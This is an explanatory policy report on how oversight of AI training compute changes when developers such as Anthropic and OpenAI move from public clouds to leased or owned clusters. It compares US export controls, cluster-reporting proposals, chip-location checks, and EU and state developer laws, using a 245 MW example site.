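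River Bend is as hard to hide as a cloud company's campus, which answers much of the worry about private clusters. But after finding a site, inspectors would still have to get inside and measure what the chips were doing, and other governments would have to trust the measurements. If they didn't, Barnett writes, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would also end ordinary use of the chips. Some governments may refuse to admit inspectors to military sites.

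Smaller sites may also matter for oversight. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want existing 20–30 MW facilities because they can start serving customers there while larger campuses are under construction. At the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI inferred for OpenAI's fleet, 25 MW would support about 24,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 operations in just under five months. Epoch AI's satellite survey generally leaves out sites below 100 MW, so it would miss most of these. Barnett warns that even if most of the world's chips stay at large sites, the rest could become numerous enough for a dangerous training run.

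### Cloud companies with a stake in their customers

Private clusters would weaken oversight less if cloud companies were never very independent of the AI developers they serve. Heim and colleagues write that Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because provider and customer both gain from rapid AI progress. They propose requiring more outside scrutiny of these companies and suggest that antitrust law could limit the closest partnerships. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

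A provider can depend on a customer without owning shares in it. Tom's Guide reports that Lambda's contract with Anthropic covers about 350 MW at one site. If Lambda cut Anthropic off, it would have to find another tenant for all of that capacity.

A developer that leases chips directly may still have these ties. San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed in June 2026 that Anthropic had discussed getting Google's financial support for leases on data centres that Anthropic would operate itself. Google guarantees the River Bend lease, so it has a financial stake in Anthropic's success there, but it lacks the view a cloud company would have of how Anthropic uses the chips.

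Still, a cloud company with a conflict of interest is better than no outside company. It keeps its own records, which investigators can compare with the developer's, and a false report would put its business with other customers at risk. Large penalties would strengthen its incentive to report accurately, as they did for banks.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without a cloud company. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises an argument by a researcher named Alexander that efficient open-weight models make oversight through large providers partly obsolete. The argument applies to both public clouds and private clusters.

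Running such a model takes only a few chips. Adapting one by training it further on a small amount of new data typically takes less than 1% of the original computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1% would be about 380 H100s running for 90 days, too little for the user to stand out among a cloud company's customers.

Training new models is also getting more efficient, though nobody knows how quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 38,000 H100s for 90 days today would, after two years, need about 4,200 at the slow end of that range and 11 at the fast end. A cloud company could still notice a customer using 4,200 H100s, but 11 could fit in a small office and would escape any oversight based on large clusters.

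Developers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens rules based on training thresholds, because the risk then depends on how someone uses a model as well as on how much computing went into training it. The paper adds that a model of GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times more computing per question. If a dangerous use did need that much, it might be possible only on a large cluster, which a provider or an inspector could monitor.

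Cloud companies could therefore still oversee the heaviest uses of open models. But Ansari notes that their checks would have to change, because customers who run models send huge numbers of small, often automated requests, while those who train them sign up for a few long jobs.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes building the checks into the chips, using hardware that can prove what it is running. Such checks could work in a public cloud, a leased data hall or a company's own data centre. The paper suggests starting with voluntary pilot programmes on the next generation of chips, which would leave the millions already installed unchanged.

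## Laws and proposals, by the party they bind

When computing moves out of the public clouds, whether a rule still works depends largely on whom it binds. A rule that binds only cloud companies no longer covers a developer that leases or buys its own chips, but the move may make no legal difference if the rule binds the chip supplier, the cluster's holder or the model's developer.

A site with 245 MW of IT power, the size of River Bend, makes a useful test case. At roughly 950 H100-equivalents per MW, the ratio Epoch AI inferred for OpenAI's fleet, it would hold about 230,000 of them:

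230,000 × 2 × 10^15 = 4.6 × 10^20 operations per second

### Rules on cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud companies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the companies' main duties would be to check and report who their foreign customers were, and to report any transaction with those customers that could lead to the training of a large AI model suited to cyberattacks. They would also have to make their foreign resellers comply, and the Commerce Secretary could forbid dealings with particular people or countries (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The department left the technical definition of a "large" model for later.

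The proposal covered only foreign customers, so Amazon would have had nothing to report about Anthropic, and Anthropic's move to direct leasing doesn't reduce the proposal's coverage. Coverage would shrink if a foreign developer stopped renting cloud compute and leased its own chips, because a finance company that leases out hardware probably doesn't count as a cloud provider.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. The reports on model training lost their legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for them. The duty to identify foreign customers came from an earlier order, so the department could still finalize that part.

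Export controls left the gap for rented chips that Egan and Heim had described. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the law covers exporting an item, re-exporting it, or transferring it within a foreign country. Renting out a chip doesn't move it, so rentals generally needed no licence.

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, Crowell & Moring (2026) reports, and by July it was waiting for a vote in the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled. The bill lets the department decide which chips and countries to cover.

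The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would apply whether or not a cloud company is involved. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, where the Secretary finds a serious security risk. A Chinese company whose engineers logged in from Beijing to chips in Malaysia would seem to fit that definition whether it owned the chips or rented them.

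### Rules on chip suppliers

The department did not wait for the bill. In November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule that took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule still controls the chips rather than the rental of computing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

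"Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits:

2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units, and 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a matching figure of about 750, citing TechCrunch. If the 245 MW site were abroad, renting a third of one per cent of it to a Chinese company would cross the limit.

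Splitting the rental among several halls wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds up computing at sites that share work over a network. The owner of a foreign data centre also needs a licence if it has been using its chips for permitted customers and then offers them to a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

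The rule makes suppliers ask about their customers' customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and that a data centre's refusal to answer is a warning sign the supplier must resolve. In effect, this is a know-your-customer rule applied through hardware sellers. The rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries. An American developer with its own cluster abroad may therefore have to check who its model customers are, even if it rents out no chips.

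The older controls generally let Chinese companies rent chips but required a licence to buy them, which is the opposite of the gap that private clusters create. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that chips for a company headquartered in China already needed a licence, whatever their destination. A Chinese company that moved from renting to owning would therefore have come under more control. The November rule brings the treatment of renting closer to that of buying.

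It also adds a licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for recipients headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. An American developer building its own site in Malaysia could use the exception, as could an American cloud company.

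The rule still applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. It therefore seems to leave out a cloud company that rents chips located in the United States to a Chinese customer, which the January 2024 proposal would have covered.

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company rents computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and sent agents to inspect sites alongside Singapore's police. The department restricted exports to Megaspeed in November 2026. A customer-identification rule would have relied on Megaspeed's own account of its customers, whereas investigators could compare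 Nvidia's sales records with the chips at the sites.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would add checks on exported chips after they are sold. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one proposed method, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and the chip answers with a coded proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A faster reply would rule out Shenzhen, but a slower one would prove little because networks also add delays.

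Accounts of the bill differ on whether it makes location checks compulsory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a statement from the bill's supporters, says the Commerce Department would have to introduce them. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 does not force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and lets some existing security practices count. A location check doesn't depend on who owns the chip, and it can't show who is using the chip or what for.

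By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which was also not yet law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated text contains a permanent ban, which covers both selling China the most advanced chips and providing remote access to such chips.

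### Rules on whoever holds a cluster

The executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This approach is the best suited to private clusters because a developer with its own chips would have had the same duty as a cloud company.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting system, published in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The text doesn't specify the size of the numbers in those operations, which makes a large difference:

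- At 8 bits, the threshold equals 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 H100s, or about 53 MW at the ratio used for the example site.
- At 16 bits, it equals 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s, or about 105 MW.

The example site is above the threshold on either reading. A 75 MW site would be above it on only one, and the 20–30 MW sites that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly looking for would be below it on both. But the proposal counted machines joined by a fast enough network whether or not they shared a building, so several small sites linked this way could count as one cluster.

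Companies would have filed quarterly reports that included any cluster they planned to acquire in the following six months and any training run above 10^26 operations. BIS would then have sent them questions about their training plans, security measures and safety tests, with 30 days to answer. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at the time, and estimated that complying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

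The duty covered people in the United States and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. It apparently would not have covered a subsidiary that a US company set up under another country's law, so a developer could have kept an overseas cluster off the register by having such a subsidiary hold it.

The proposal also doesn't settle who must report a cluster under a direct lease. At River Bend, "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster could describe both Big Sky, which is buying the chips, and Anthropic, which will lease them. Duplicate reports would be harmless if officials could match them, but if each company expects another to file, there may be no report at all, so a rule would need to specify who must file.

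The government collected this sort of information once, through a compulsory survey that BIS sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, large models. The proposed permanent system relied on an order that was revoked a year later, and none of the later federal measures described here puts a similar duty on cluster holders. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information about industries that support national defence. A later president could use those powers again as long as Congress keeps them in force.

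The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The requirement would apply to both a cloud company's site and a developer's own site.

### Rules on developers

Developer laws apply to the company that makes a model, so the company can't avoid them by moving to a private cluster. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari notes that this part of the Act is in force. At 34% of its 16-bit peak, the example site could perform that many operations in about a day and a half.

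The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A cloud company would do much of this protection if the developer rented a cluster, but a developer with its own cluster has to do it or hire someone who can. The Act also requires developers to document how much computing they used to train a model, but this record is not an inventory of their clusters.

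These duties apply only if there is a connection with the EU, usually because the developer offers the model there. A US company that trained a model on its own cluster and used it only inside the United States might have no duties under the Act.

California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the example site could perform in about 15 days. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

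The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, may change how these laws interact. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Democratic representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than itself. Her version would also require audits of developers that use AI to help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

The White House accord of September 2026 also focuses on developers, but it has no legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, who could examine a private cluster as easily as a rented one if the developer gave them access. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, are not on the list.

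All the computing thresholds in these laws apply to training, so a developer could stay below them by training a smaller model and running it for longer. In an example from Ansari, a model trained with 10^24 operations has abilities that would otherwise take 10^26, and it would fall below both the EU and California thresholds. A register of clusters would still list the hardware the model ran on.

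### The 245 MW site under each arrangement

Suppose the example site is in the United States, and an American developer uses all of it to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and also sells that model in the EU. The table shows who would have a duty under each arrangement.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Rented from a cloud company | Directly leased | Owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
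| Customer identification (January 2024) | Proposed | Nobody, because the customer is American | Nobody | Nobody |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force | Nobody, because the chips stay in the US | Nobody | Nobody |
| Chip Security Act | Awaiting passage | Nobody, because the chips stay in the US | Nobody | Nobody |
| Cluster reporting (September 2024) | Proposed under an order since revoked | Cloud company | Chip owner, developer or both | Developer |
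| EU and California developer laws | In force | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The rules in force are the same under every arrangement. They impose duties only on the developer, and those duties concern its models. No federal rule in the table currently requires anyone to tell the government that the site exists, even if it is part of a public cloud.

If a foreign developer used the site as a cloud customer, the proposal of January 2024 would have required the cloud company to identify the developer and report a large training run. If the developer leased or bought the chips instead, probably nobody would have had to do either. The Remote Access Security Act could fill part of this gap if the developer ran the cluster from abroad, but only after Congress passed it and BIS wrote rules under it.

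If the site were in Malaysia instead, the chip rules would apply too. A Chinese company's supplier would need a licence whether the company rented more than the equivalent of 750 H100s there or bought them. For an American developer, owning and renting would differ mainly in whose headquarters counted. The developer's own site could qualify for the exception from the Malaysian licence requirement, but a Malaysian neocloud buying the same chips to rent to the developer might not.

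### What governments would no longer learn

Of the rules in this group, only customer-identification rules clearly cover less when computing moves out of public clouds. Export controls, cluster registers and developer laws cover as much as before, although a register would need clear rules on direct leases. But the rules that still apply can produce less reliable information.

Under the reporting system proposed in 2024, the government would receive reports from two companies if the developer rented the site. The cloud company would report a cluster capable of 4.6 × 10^20 operations per second, and the developer would report its training runs. Over a 90-day quarter, the site could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations at 34% of its 16-bit peak. If the developer reported no run above 10^26 operations, officials could ask the cloud company for billing, power and network records of the site's activity.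 If the developer owned the site, both reports and all the internal records would come from the developer.

Verification would weaken most, since it is the role in which a cloud company is hardest to replace. A register would record that the cluster exists, and a developer law might lead to a report after an incident, but neither provides an independent account of how the cluster was used in the weeks between.

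For American developers, this is mostly information that governments could have required from cloud companies but do not receive now. The exception is the records investigators can already subpoena from cloud companies, because in a private cluster the company under investigation holds the only complete set.
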